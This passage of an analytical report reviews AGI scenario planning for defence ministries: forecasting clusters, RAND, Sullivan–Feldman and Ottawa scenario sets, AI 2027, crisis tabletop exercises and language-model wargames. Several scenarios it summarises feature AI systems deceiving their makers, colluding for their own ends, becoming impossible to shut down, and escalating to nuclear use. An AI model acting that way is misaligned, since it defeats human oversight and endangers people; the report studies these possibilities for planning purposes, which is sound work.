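False alarms make a trigger less useful. Suppose the ministry in the example keeps its current strategy but switches to hedging when an indicator goes off. If a sudden lead is coming, the warning has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in time to cut the loss from 80 to 45. Under slow diffusion, there is a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, which raises the loss from 5 to 20. If the chance of a sudden lead is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 11.9, slightly worse than the 11.75 from ignoring the indicator. If that chance is 20 per cent and the chance of a narrow lead stays at 15 per cent, the expected loss is 19.8, compared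 with 23 for keeping the current strategy throughout and 24 for hedging from the start.

### Where the method goes wrong

A good story can seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following the one before, the story has a 33 per cent chance of coming true. A sixth step at the same odds reduces that to 26 per cent, even if it makes the story more convincing. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of someone who thinks a war with China over a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause. That is impossible, because a war from any cause includes one over the Taiwan Strait. People who have imagined a future in detail are also quicker to see signs that it is arriving.

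Planners tend to prefer comfortable futures, a habit Sarma and colleagues also warn against. An air force that wants new fighters has little reason to imagine a world in which cheap drones defeat them. Three scenarios, as in the example above, can make this worse because readers may treat the middle one as the forecast and ignore the others. Asking outsiders to write the most unwelcome scenario would help, provided the people responsible for the budget have to respond to it.

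A set of scenarios can also be too broad to guide decisions. In 2020 RAND described four possible futures for China in 2050, ranging from a country that dominates the world to one in collapse. A single strategy for all four is difficult to write.

There is little evidence that scenario planning improves decisions. The usual example is Shell, which reportedly rose from seventh to second among the big oil companies, but Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* notes that scholars dispute whether scenarios were the reason. Shell differed from its competitors in other ways, and we can't know how it would have done without scenarios. strategy+business reports that most companies that write scenarios struggle to base real decisions on them. In a 2013 experiment, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made people less likely to be swayed by how a choice was worded. This is encouraging,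 but it doesn't show that scenario planning would help a defense ministry choose the right weapons.

Governments have to plan for AGI somehow. Relying on a single forecast of it has a poor record, and the effectiveness of scenario planning mostly hasn't been measured. Scenario planning still seems worth using if it stays cheap and officials don't mistake the scenarios for knowledge.

### Joining scenarios to forecasts

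Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenario planning with forecasting, because forecasters are good at what scenario planners find hardest. Tetlock recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, and the best of them scored 30 per cent better than CIA analysts with access to secret information. But even the best forecasters do little better than guessing when predicting events three to five years away, and questions about strategy usually concern a more distant future.

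The proposal is to break each long-term scenario into a cluster of short-term questions that forecasters can answer. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails the test, but "Will China's economy grow by more than ten per cent in 2023?" passes. The second was one of the questions suggested for the scenario in which China dominates. Growth turned out to be about 5 per cent, which is weak evidence against that scenario.

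For a sudden lead in AGI, a cluster might include these questions:

- Will Epoch AI estimate at the end of 2027 that the best Chinese model is more than 12 months behind the best American one?
- Will METR report before 2028 that AI progress has reached four times its earlier pace?
- Will any country field a new type of missile within 18 months of approving its design?

Suppose the ministry starts with a 5 per cent chance of a sudden lead, and each of these events is three times as likely if a sudden lead is coming as if it isn't. One such event raises the chance to about 14 per cent, which isn't enough to change the plan. Two raise it to 32 per cent, well past the point where hedging becomes the better choice. This assumes that the events are independent. If two of them came from the same company's data, together they might be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

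If forecasters began to raise their estimates on most of the questions, officials could start preparing before anything happened. Varied questions make it less likely that one dramatic headline will persuade everyone that a particular future has arrived. They should include some whose answers would count against the scenario.

This remedy is fallible too, because forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. A ministry could track forecasters' accuracy and give more weight to those who do well on AI questions, but this takes time, and a sudden lead might not allow much. Scoblic and Tetlock think the biggest obstacle is organisational, because daily business takes up officials' attention and the forecasts go unread. A ministry could address this by tying the forecasting questions to the budget, so that anyone requesting money for a 30-year weapons programme had to say which answers would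 make them cancel it.

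## The scenarios that have been written

A ministry that wants to plan with scenarios can start from existing ones. Since early 2025, a former American national security adviser, researchers at RAND and a Canadian think tank have each published a set. They chose different uncertainties to vary, which explains much of the difference in their advice.

### What the authors vary

The simplest set comes from Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman is a law student who built AI systems for the US government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to imitate American advances later. Two answers to each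 question make eight worlds:

| World | Superintelligence? | Easy to catch up? | China racing? | What the United States would face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | A struggle to get there first, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Sole possession, and the problem of how to use it |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rapid spread to many actors, so resilience matters most |
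| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | A brief lead, which it could spend on defences |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | A long, grinding innovation race |
| 6 | No | No | No | A comfortable lead, with time for safety |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | A race to spread its AI systems abroad |
| 8 | No | Yes | No | Something like the contest over 5G phone networks |

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) also describes eight futures, but it derives them by combining two possibilities for who develops AGI, a single actor or several, with four outcomes: AGI empowers the United States, it empowers US adversaries, it weakens both, or its development stops. In "The New '90s", for example, AI favours attackers, so the US government takes direct control of it, and rivals fall more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in applying it. In "Authoritarian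 Advantage", China's leaders use AGI for surveillance and for the honest advice that their subordinates are afraid to give. In "The AGI Coup", AI systems work together for their own ends and become so essential that nobody can turn them off.

This makes the RAND set harder to use for testing policies. A planner can ask how a policy would fare in one of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds, but Pavel and colleagues have already decided who gains in theirs. Some of the RAND futures also fit their categories loosely. "The Corked Bottle" is meant to show a halt to AGI, yet the United States and China sign a treaty and then quietly continue development. "Mushroom Cloud Computing", meant to show a war that stops AGI, ends with China contemplating a move against Taiwan.

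The notes after each story are more useful, because Pavel and colleagues list the assumptions that story depends on. For instance, a future in which democracies lead together depends on a lead in AI bringing a geopolitical advantage. The researchers admit this is unclear, since a country that copies quickly might get the same benefits.

The Ottawa scenarios come from a one-day workshop on 26 March 2025. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. As described by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, the set varies how capable AI is in 2030 (five levels), whether people can reliably control it, and whether many actors, two or only one are at the frontier. That makes 30 combinations, from which they developed five futures:

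- AI Stall. AI is barely better than in 2026, but it is more reliable and far more widely used.
- Precarious Precipice. AI outperforms people at many tasks and seems to be one breakthrough short of AGI.
- Hypercompetition. Two or more companies or governments control superintelligent systems.
- Hyperpower. Only one does.
- Rogue ASI. Nobody controls the superintelligence, and it destroys or disempowers humanity.

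The sets differ most in how they treat control of AI. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control as a risk in several worlds, but it isn't one of their three questions. Pavel and colleagues concentrate that risk in one of their eight futures. Cass-Beggs and da Mota make control one of their main variables. They think people are very unlikely to control a superintelligence that arrives by 2030, but they included futures in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are counting on that outcome.

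### How the authors chose their futures

Sullivan and Feldman present an argument without interviews or data. Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and then interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. The interviewees disliked treating the outcome as a simple American win or loss, so the team expanded it to four possibilities. Most of the interviewees were AI experts, and the team warns that the scenarios may therefore overemphasise technical factors.

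In Ottawa, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed scenarios from a background paper they had received beforehand. They mostly reacted to these scenarios rather than proposing their own. When one group considered a scenario in which only China had superintelligence, some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody identified a benefit. Participants at a workshop in Beijing would presumably have said the same about a scenario in which only the United States had it.

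Pavel and colleagues looked for the futures that would matter most rather than the likeliest ones. Cass-Beggs and da Mota did the same, but also favoured futures that governments had neglected. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. That is a good reason to write such scenarios, but five alarming futures aren't evidence that an alarming future is likely.

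The sets are also less independent than they look. The RAND and Ottawa teams both cite the scenario *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM. If a popular idea in this small literature is wrong, the mistake may appear in several sets.

These scenarios also become outdated quickly. The Precarious Precipice scenario for 2030 includes AI agents that complete coding and engineering tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. By late 2026, models had already done this on AISI's test networks, though not yet reliably in AI research. The same scenario includes millions of humanoid robots, which are much further off.

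### What advice follows

Sullivan and Feldman's scenarios differ in the terms of competition, and their advice is mostly about how to compete. They advise officials to pick the scenario that seems most likely, prepare for the most dangerous ones, and prefer policies that work in several scenarios or can be reversed. The National Security Council would test policies against the scenarios, and intelligence agencies would watch for shifts from one scenario to another.

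Picking one world is risky even for a confident official. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of each of the three answers, and treats them as independent, should give the chosen world a probability of only

*0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34*

The plan would then rest on a world that has about a two-in-three chance of not occurring. The answers also aren't really independent. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reaches superintelligence, so World 2 might quickly turn into World 1. Their advice to hedge reduces the problem, but a ministry might do better to ask which uncertainty would change its budget most than to pick the most likely world.

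Cass-Beggs and da Mota vary control across their scenarios, and their advice is mostly about cooperation. They want governments to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until the risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process. They deliberately ignore whether this is politically feasible now, arguing that a crisis can make unthinkable policies acceptable. Meanwhile, countries without leading AI companies could prepare agreements for the leading powers to join later.

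Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide policies into "no regrets" measures, which help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which help mainly in one. They think even a cautious government may have to start both immediately, rather than hold the bets in reserve, because AI could advance suddenly and acting now is fairly cheap. But some of the bets conflict. The bet for a stall is to remove regulations that slow AI adoption, while the bets for the Precarious Precipice include international limits on how much of society AI may run. A government could promote adoption while drafting the limits, but it couldn't fully pursue both.

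Pavel and colleagues say they aren't making specific recommendations, then conclude that the United States should invest in its AI lead, build alliances around shared rules and develop safety measures. Few American officials would object to any of this, so it doesn't help them choose.

The fourth work, the European report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, assesses Europe's readiness for a fast AGI transition rather than presenting a set of scenarios. Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 publications, judged that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, and concluded that Europe wasn't ready. Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its companies' models trail the best by 6 to 12 months. The European Union may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic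 decline.

The main recommendation is that the president of the European Commission request an AGI preparedness report, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. This is the only advice here that one named official could act on immediately, though another report seems a modest response to such a diagnosis.

| Work | What varies | What stays fixed | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
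| Eight AI worlds | Superintelligence, ease of copying, China's strategy | A contest led by two powers | Choose a likely world, then hedge |
| RAND's eight futures | Number of AGI developers, and who gains | AGI is possible and transformative | Keep the American lead, build alliances, improve safety |
| Ottawa's five futures | Capability, control, number of leading developers | The date, 2030 | Prepare for superintelligence and for international limits |
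| European report | Nothing, since it tests readiness for one future | AGI may come soon | Commission an EU preparedness report |

### One policy in several worlds

American controls on exports of AI chips are a good test, because their value depends on nearly everything these authors vary. Sullivan has a stake in the answer, since the Biden administration introduced sweeping controls in 2022 while he was national security adviser. Even so, he and Feldman don't defend the controls everywhere. They discuss them in the four worlds where China is racing:

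- In World 1, where superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, Washington would tighten controls as far as it could enforce them.
- In World 3, where it is easy to copy, the value depends on why. If China has built its own chips and the systems around them, the controls are essentially useless. If it is stealing or imitating models, they still buy some time.
- In World 5, where AI levels off but catching up is hard, controls still slow China, but Washington must avoid hindering sales of American AI abroad.
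- In World 7, where AI levels off and copying is easy, controls do little and could even weaken America's position in the race to spread its systems.

Controls help the United States in one of Pavel and colleagues' futures, "The New '90s", but fail in another, "The Wild Frontier", where alternative producers soon make advanced chips. In a third, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", they are one of the pressures that make China consider drastic action. The Ottawa participants who discussed two rival state-run superintelligences thought controls were necessary, but wanted governments to design them to avoid inflaming tensions.

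A government could accept that superintelligence is coming and still disagree about chip controls. The case for them depends largely on how China catches up, and the evidence from late 2026 is mixed. If IFP is right that Chinese companies make up for about half of America's computing advantage by copying American models, the controls are working, but imperfectly. Officials should watch how much AI training in China runs on Chinese chips, because a large rise would make the worst version of World 3 more likely.

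Export controls are also not fully reversible. Washington could lift them quickly, but any Chinese chip industry that had grown up in response would remain.

Hardening nuclear command systems depends on far fewer assumptions. It would be most valuable in World 1 or World 3, where a rival might have superintelligent hackers, but it would also protect against ordinary hackers in World 8. It works whether or not China is racing, and it gives a rival little reason to panic unless the government also hands launch decisions to a dead-hand system. It might be useless against Ottawa's Rogue ASI, or against a single superpower with the nearly unlimited abilities that Cass-Beggs and da Mota imagine, but even then the government would lose only the money it spent. Frelinger and Mueller look for measures of this kind.

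None of these scenarios includes the cost of the measures, though, and almost any precaution looks sensible when its cost is left out. A ministry would have to add the costs before using the scenarios to compare budgets.

### AI 2027, a story with dates

*AI 2027* tells a single story, mostly month by month, that splits only at the end. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They developed the story partly through role-play exercises.

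A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI to speed up its own research. In mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power and is roughly six months behind. Its government starts to merge the country's AI research and gather its chips at a site beside a nuclear power station. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. The United States responds with cyberattacks, which do little damage because the site is well protected, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

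By March, OpenBrain's AI is better at programming than any person, and by September it has one that surpasses human AI researchers. American officials consider how they might bomb Chinese data centres and worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. In October a leaked memo reveals that the newest model may be deceiving its makers. A committee of company and government leaders has to decide whether to keep using it.

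In one ending they do, and the American and Chinese AIs later arrange a false peace that serves their own purposes. In 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee switches to AI that people can understand better. The United States eventually reaches a deal with China, but a small group of Americans has enormous power.

The story is good at showing how separate dangers could combine. In it, theft shortens the American lead, which makes officials less willing to slow down and therefore less careful about the AI itself. Readers of a table of possible worlds could easily miss a sequence like this.

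Because it gives dates, people can also check it, which nobody can do with World 3. Its authors graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. A later assessment put it at about 75 per cent. The superhuman programmer was due 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028, and at 75 per cent it would take about 31 months and arrive around November 2027. These dates are rough, because in the story AI speeds up its own development. But a delay of eight to twelve months would make little difference to a ministry's ten-year plan.

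The grades are little evidence about the security storyline, because most of it is set after 2025. Its starting point has held up well, since China's actual share of computing power and its lag behind American models are both close to the story's figures. But Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba still appear to work separately, and the copying that American companies complain about is mostly distillation rather than the theft of whole models.

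Critics have attacked both the forecast and the story. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a physicist who writes as "titotal" examined the mathematics behind the dates. One of the growth curves assumed that the length of task AI could complete would keep doubling, and that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, all the later ones together, however many there are, bring the total to only

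*T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T*

If the first doubling in task length took 4.5 months, the curve would have AI completing tasks of any length after 45 months, whether it started with tasks that take an hour or a second. A curve that gives nearly the same answer from any starting point makes little use of the data. The authors also used other curves, accepted some of the criticism and later replaced the model.

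In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted the fast timeline for the sake of argument. He objected that the scenario makes the leading AI almost godlike while everyone else's defences barely improve. If AI can cure most diseases by 2029, for example, people should also be much better at detecting and resisting an engineered plague. His objection resembles Weisiger's point that enemies adapt, and it is fair unless one actor keeps the best AI to itself.

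The title "AI 2027" also led many readers to take the whole story as a prediction. At publication, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the breakthrough, but most of them expected it to take somewhat longer. A planner should treat the story as one possible path and ask where a government could have changed course.

### The futures that are missing

Nearly all this work is about the United States and China, including *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report published in August by CNAS, a Washington think tank. The two countries lead in AI, but focusing on them leaves out some important possibilities. Pavel and colleagues considered a future in which AGI strengthens both the United States and its adversaries relative to everyone else, but they merged it with other futures because one side would probably gain more. It might be the most important future for India, Brazil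 or Poland.

Middle powers mostly appear as allies, customers or victims. Sullivan and Feldman want partners to adopt American systems, and the Ottawa participants worried about middle powers caught between rival blocs. But Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that Washington can't keep chip-making equipment and materials from its adversaries without allied help, so some of those allies can choose whether to give it. A useful scenario might follow a Dutch or Japanese government that refuses to tighten export controls further. Another might follow a Gulf state whose data centres serve the American military, now that Iran has bombed some of them.

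Slow military adoption gets even less attention. None of the sets varies how long a military takes to turn better AI into trained units with working weapons. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list the rate at which governments adopt AI among the variables they left out, and participants discussing the AI Stall worried that institutional inertia would make security services miss changes. In several of RAND's futures, militaries adopt AGI quickly because the story depends on it. Yet the speed of military adoption is central to the sceptics' case, and it also affects how long a leader would have a new weapon to itself.

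None of these sets includes a full scenario for the future that the Perry World House panel expected, in which AGI arrives gradually and reinforces existing patterns of power. Pavel and colleagues exclude it by assuming that AGI will be transformative. Cass-Beggs and da Mota set aside all six combinations in which AI reaches human level by 2030 and stops there, because they think superintelligence would follow almost at once. Sullivan and Feldman's Worlds 5 to 8 come closest, but in three of them spreading AI abroad becomes a central aim of American policy, and in World 6 the United States uses AI to entrench its advantage.

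It would be fair to reply that governments already plan for a future much like the present. But those plans rarely cover how AGI could exist and change so little. The writer of a proper scenario would have to explain why AI that can do a researcher's job doesn't greatly speed up AI research, or why faster research doesn't reach the armed forces. Perhaps experiments still take months, or every country's shipyards are full until 2040. If the writer couldn't find a believable explanation, that would count against the panel's view. If there were one, planners would know which facts to check each year and could estimate more fairly what hedging costs if the disaster never comes.

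## What crisis exercises have shown

A scenario writer can say that the government shut down the infected robots and move on to the next event. In an exercise, the person playing the defence secretary has to say who gives that order, under what law, and whether the robots have an off switch. If none of the players knows, they have found a gap in the government's plans, even if the crisis is far-fetched. Players also have to make decisions quickly, with incomplete reports, while colleagues argue for something else.

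### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

The largest series of AGI exercises simulates the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where cabinet members and agency heads agree on their advice to the president. Ten to 16 players take these roles, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend one. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players advise again. An exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation.

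Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year or so, with more than 1,400 player hours. That works out to about 13 players per run. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now counts hundreds of simulations. Reports on three of the scenarios cover 20 runs in total. RAND Europe and its partners have used the same method with European officials.

| Scenario | The crisis | Runs |
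|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has got there and asks for government support. | 6 |
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls. | 4 |
| Viral Uplift | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. | 10 |
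| FlowGPT (Europe) | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Then an equally capable open-weight model appears with few safeguards. | 3 |

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the Robot Insurgency runs in most detail. In the first turn, every group wanted to know who was responsible for the attack, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If it was China, players thought the attack would be an act of war and the United States should move to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help at once to lock down networks.

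Players naturally asked who the culprit was, since the designers had withheld this. The more useful finding is that the responses were incompatible, so a wrong guess in the first few days could make the right one unavailable later.

Every group also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but players doubted that the government could do this. They didn't know which systems were vulnerable, and many of the robots might have come from foreign manufacturers. With no better list available, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue AI but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone networks they were planning to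 coordinate on. Players in two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether citizens should destroy suspicious machines themselves.

In Two Moonshots, players who heard the same briefing gave opposite advice. According to another *Infinite Potential* report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity would give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. The exercise couldn't settle who was right, but it showed which belief the advice depended on. The players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether an AGI lead would last, which no government can do yet.

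Participants in the Viral Uplift exercise disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people most likely to misuse them. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that the 119 participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also debated what the thresholds for deterrence and escalation might be, which are much harder to determine when the first release is an accident.

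The European exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, had 15 to 20 senior officials in each session. The officials had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its own model's risks, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Their government had funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake.

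RAND makes modest claims for these exercises. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. Smith and colleagues call their results an initial view, warn that their list of missing capabilities is incomplete, and note that they made small changes to the scenario between runs. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places in the four runs. One "Principals Committee" consisted of nine junior analysts, two senior ones and one current or former government staff member. Such a group can find weaknesses in a plan, but its decisions are poor evidence of what a real cabinet would do.

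### The exercises of the 1990s

RAND first used the format to study what the spread of nuclear weapons would mean after the Cold War. For *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) put four crises to 239 people from government, the armed forces, research organisations and the press. Teams of six to 12 wrote three memos to the president, one set on the day a crisis broke out, one on the day after someone had used a nuclear weapon, and one months or years earlier, when there was still time to prevent it.

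The designers considered having a second team play the new nuclear power, but decided against it because the games might diverge and be hard to compare. They also rejected a questionnaire, partly because percentages would suggest more precision than the designers could claim. They picked the players deliberately and said that the findings had no statistical relevance.

Most players wanted to stay out of nuclear conflicts in South Asia and the former Soviet Union, and to fight in Korea or the Middle East with conventional weapons. Many doubted that a large nuclear arsenal still benefited the United States. There is little sign that this changed policy, since the country still has thousands of warheads. The teams also discussed the possibility that Ukraine might want security guarantees before giving up the Soviet weapons on its soil. Ukraine received assurances in 1994, but the governments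 involved had been negotiating over the weapons regardless of the exercises.

In 1995 RAND applied the method to cyberspace for the Pentagon. In the scenario, set around 2000, Iran threatens Saudi Arabia while communication systems fail in the United States and elsewhere. One of the attacks cuts CNN's satellite signal, according to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996). *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports that the exercise was run six times and revised along the way, while a short RAND brief, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, reports three runs. The players, who included telecommunications executives as well as officials, widely agreed that someone in the president's own office should take charge of the problem.

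In 1998 President Clinton appointed a national coordinator for protecting infrastructure to the National Security Council staff. But RAND's exercise was one influence among several. Clinton had already set up a commission on infrastructure protection, which ran its own war games. Washington Technology (1997) reported that an organisation other than RAND designed these games, and that they were meant partly to win over companies that feared regulation. RAND kept working for the Defense Department, and Molander, Wilson and colleagues (1998) developed a strategy framework for it in *Strategic Information Warfare Rising*.

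The Pentagon exercise Eligible Receiver 97 has a much stronger claim to have changed policy. According to History News Network's *1990s US Cyber Exercise Included Mock Terror Strikes and Hostage Simulations*, the exercise led directly to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command, and informed the commission's report. National Security Agency hackers playing North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces got into real military networks, which is harder for officials to dismiss than an imaginary attack.

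### Games with an opponent

In RAND's exercises, China's behaviour is scripted rather than decided by a player, so the exercises can show whether Americans would threaten Beijing but not whether the threat would work. In other games, people play the rivals, but the results depend more on the designers' rules.

Intelligence Rising, a game that Shahar Avin and colleagues developed from work at Cambridge and Oxford, covers years of AI development instead of a single crisis. Teams playing governments and technology companies invest in research, work towards more advanced AI and take other actions, some in secret. Facilitators decide the results, partly by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games played over four years. It reports that AI races were destabilising, that teams often reached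 international agreements but struggled to make them last, and that computer security mattered a great deal. Good endings usually required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

These patterns come from what facilitators remembered and thought important, and the rules also contribute to them. Under these rules, research leads towards transformative AI and rushing it is dangerous, so players who race will tend to get into trouble. Players can't discover that AI levels off for 20 years or that safety is easy unless the designers allow for it.

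The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, runs a shorter exercise that starts when AI is about to take over AI research. Roughly a dozen players, often AI researchers and policy specialists, represent the leading company, the American and Chinese governments, and others. One player represents the AI systems, and the outcome depends heavily on whether those systems share their makers' goals. Accounts of the runs often describe leaders who press on despite warning signs because they fear a rival, though some runs end in a slowdown or a deal.

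The facilitator largely decides how fast the AI improves, so the exercise isn't evidence against sceptics who dispute that speed. It also isn't independent support for *AI 2027*, which says that about 25 such games informed its story. The games can test whether people who accept a fast takeoff would still slow down when they had the chance.

The effect of the rules is easiest to see in an exercise that the Washington think tank CSIS ran for members of Congress on 21 July 2026. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how the lawmakers defended American transport networks in a simulated 2027 crisis over Taiwan, against an AI agent of the same name that played Beijing. Each side allocated tokens across ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by having at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The lawmakers spread their defences widely. The agent concentrated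 on West Coast ports, which it disrupted for three to five days, and later corrupted the software that schedules cargo.

CSIS concludes that a trained agent can mimic Beijing effectively, but winning targets in the exercise might not show this. Suppose each side had 30 tokens and the defenders put three on each of ten targets. If an attacker needed six tokens to win a target, it could win five. A program that knew nothing about China could do equally well by picking five targets at random. CSIS trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, which leaves out any that nobody detected. Nobody could compare the agent's choices with Beijing's actual plans.

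### Language models as players

Researchers have also run exercises in which AI played every side. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, each time having copies of one model play eight fictional countries for 14 turns. The models chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack, and the researchers scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. GPT-4-Base, which hadn't had the usual safety training, was the most violent. These models are now so old that the results are mainly of historical interest.

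For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, though full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply.

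If governments behaved like the models, the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba would probably have led to nuclear war, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Unlike governments, the models had no cities to lose, no voters or allies to answer to and no officials who might refuse an order. They may also have learned more about nuclear crises from fiction and strategic theory than from the record of leaders backing down. Small changes in the rules also mattered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive in games with a known deadline.

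*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how 214 national security experts and language models imitating teams of them responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made surprisingly little difference.

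These studies measure how certain models behave under certain instructions. The results matter to any government considering using such a model as an adviser, and they might offer some insight into bargaining with AI systems. Payne himself thinks simulations need calibrating against human reasoning before strategists rely on them.

### How much can a game prove?

The obvious weakness of the exercises with people is their small sample. If all four Robot Insurgency groups raised an issue, that would still be statistically consistent with only about 40 per cent of similar groups raising it. This estimate also assumes that the groups were independent, but the same team invited them all and wrote the crisis they discussed. RAND found many of its players through recommendations and sought people interested in AI, so its groups may have included few officials who consider AGI a distraction. Several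 of the programme's funders are known for their concern about catastrophic risks from AI, though RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

Exercises may also make people more worried. Molander and colleagues noticed in 1995 that players' views of the cyber threat almost always shifted during the exercise, apparently towards greater concern. Their own views shifted in the same way. Players may have been learning about the threat, or it may be that anyone who spends hours on a disaster starts to find it likely. A control group that spent the same time on a less dramatic briefing would help to distinguish these explanations.

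Wargames can be run as controlled experiments. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer report on a wargame with 580 players. They varied whether a team's own nuclear command system had a cyber weakness and whether the team could exploit one in the enemy's. Vulnerable teams didn't rush to use nuclear weapons, but teams that could exploit a weakness in the enemy's system tended to do so. RAND's AGI exercises haven't yet produced this kind of finding about the effect of a single change.

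Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future runs of the exercise might be able to identify the attacker quickly. RAND could give that ability to a randomly chosen half of the groups to test whether better attribution leads to better decisions or only to faster ones.

Outsiders would need to see the results, but this is difficult because participants may need privacy to speak candidly. Defense One (2026) reported that organisers of the July exercise asked journalists to leave the room so that lawmakers and their staff could speak freely. Publishing anonymous votes and the reasons for them would be a reasonable compromise.

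Some questions that exercises raise are equally useful whether one group asks them or fifty do. If a group asks whether the government can disable a particular type of delivery robot, officials can call the manufacturer the next morning to find out. A cheap two-hour exercise with analysts is good enough for raising such questions. It becomes misleading only when someone uses it to claim that a president would choose cooperation over war.

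### Old ideas under pressure

The players used plenty of existing strategy. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the chaos, a back channel to Beijing, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. Most of these would be familiar to a nuclear or cyber strategist. They are sensible measures for dealing with states, and the backups would help no matter who was attacking.

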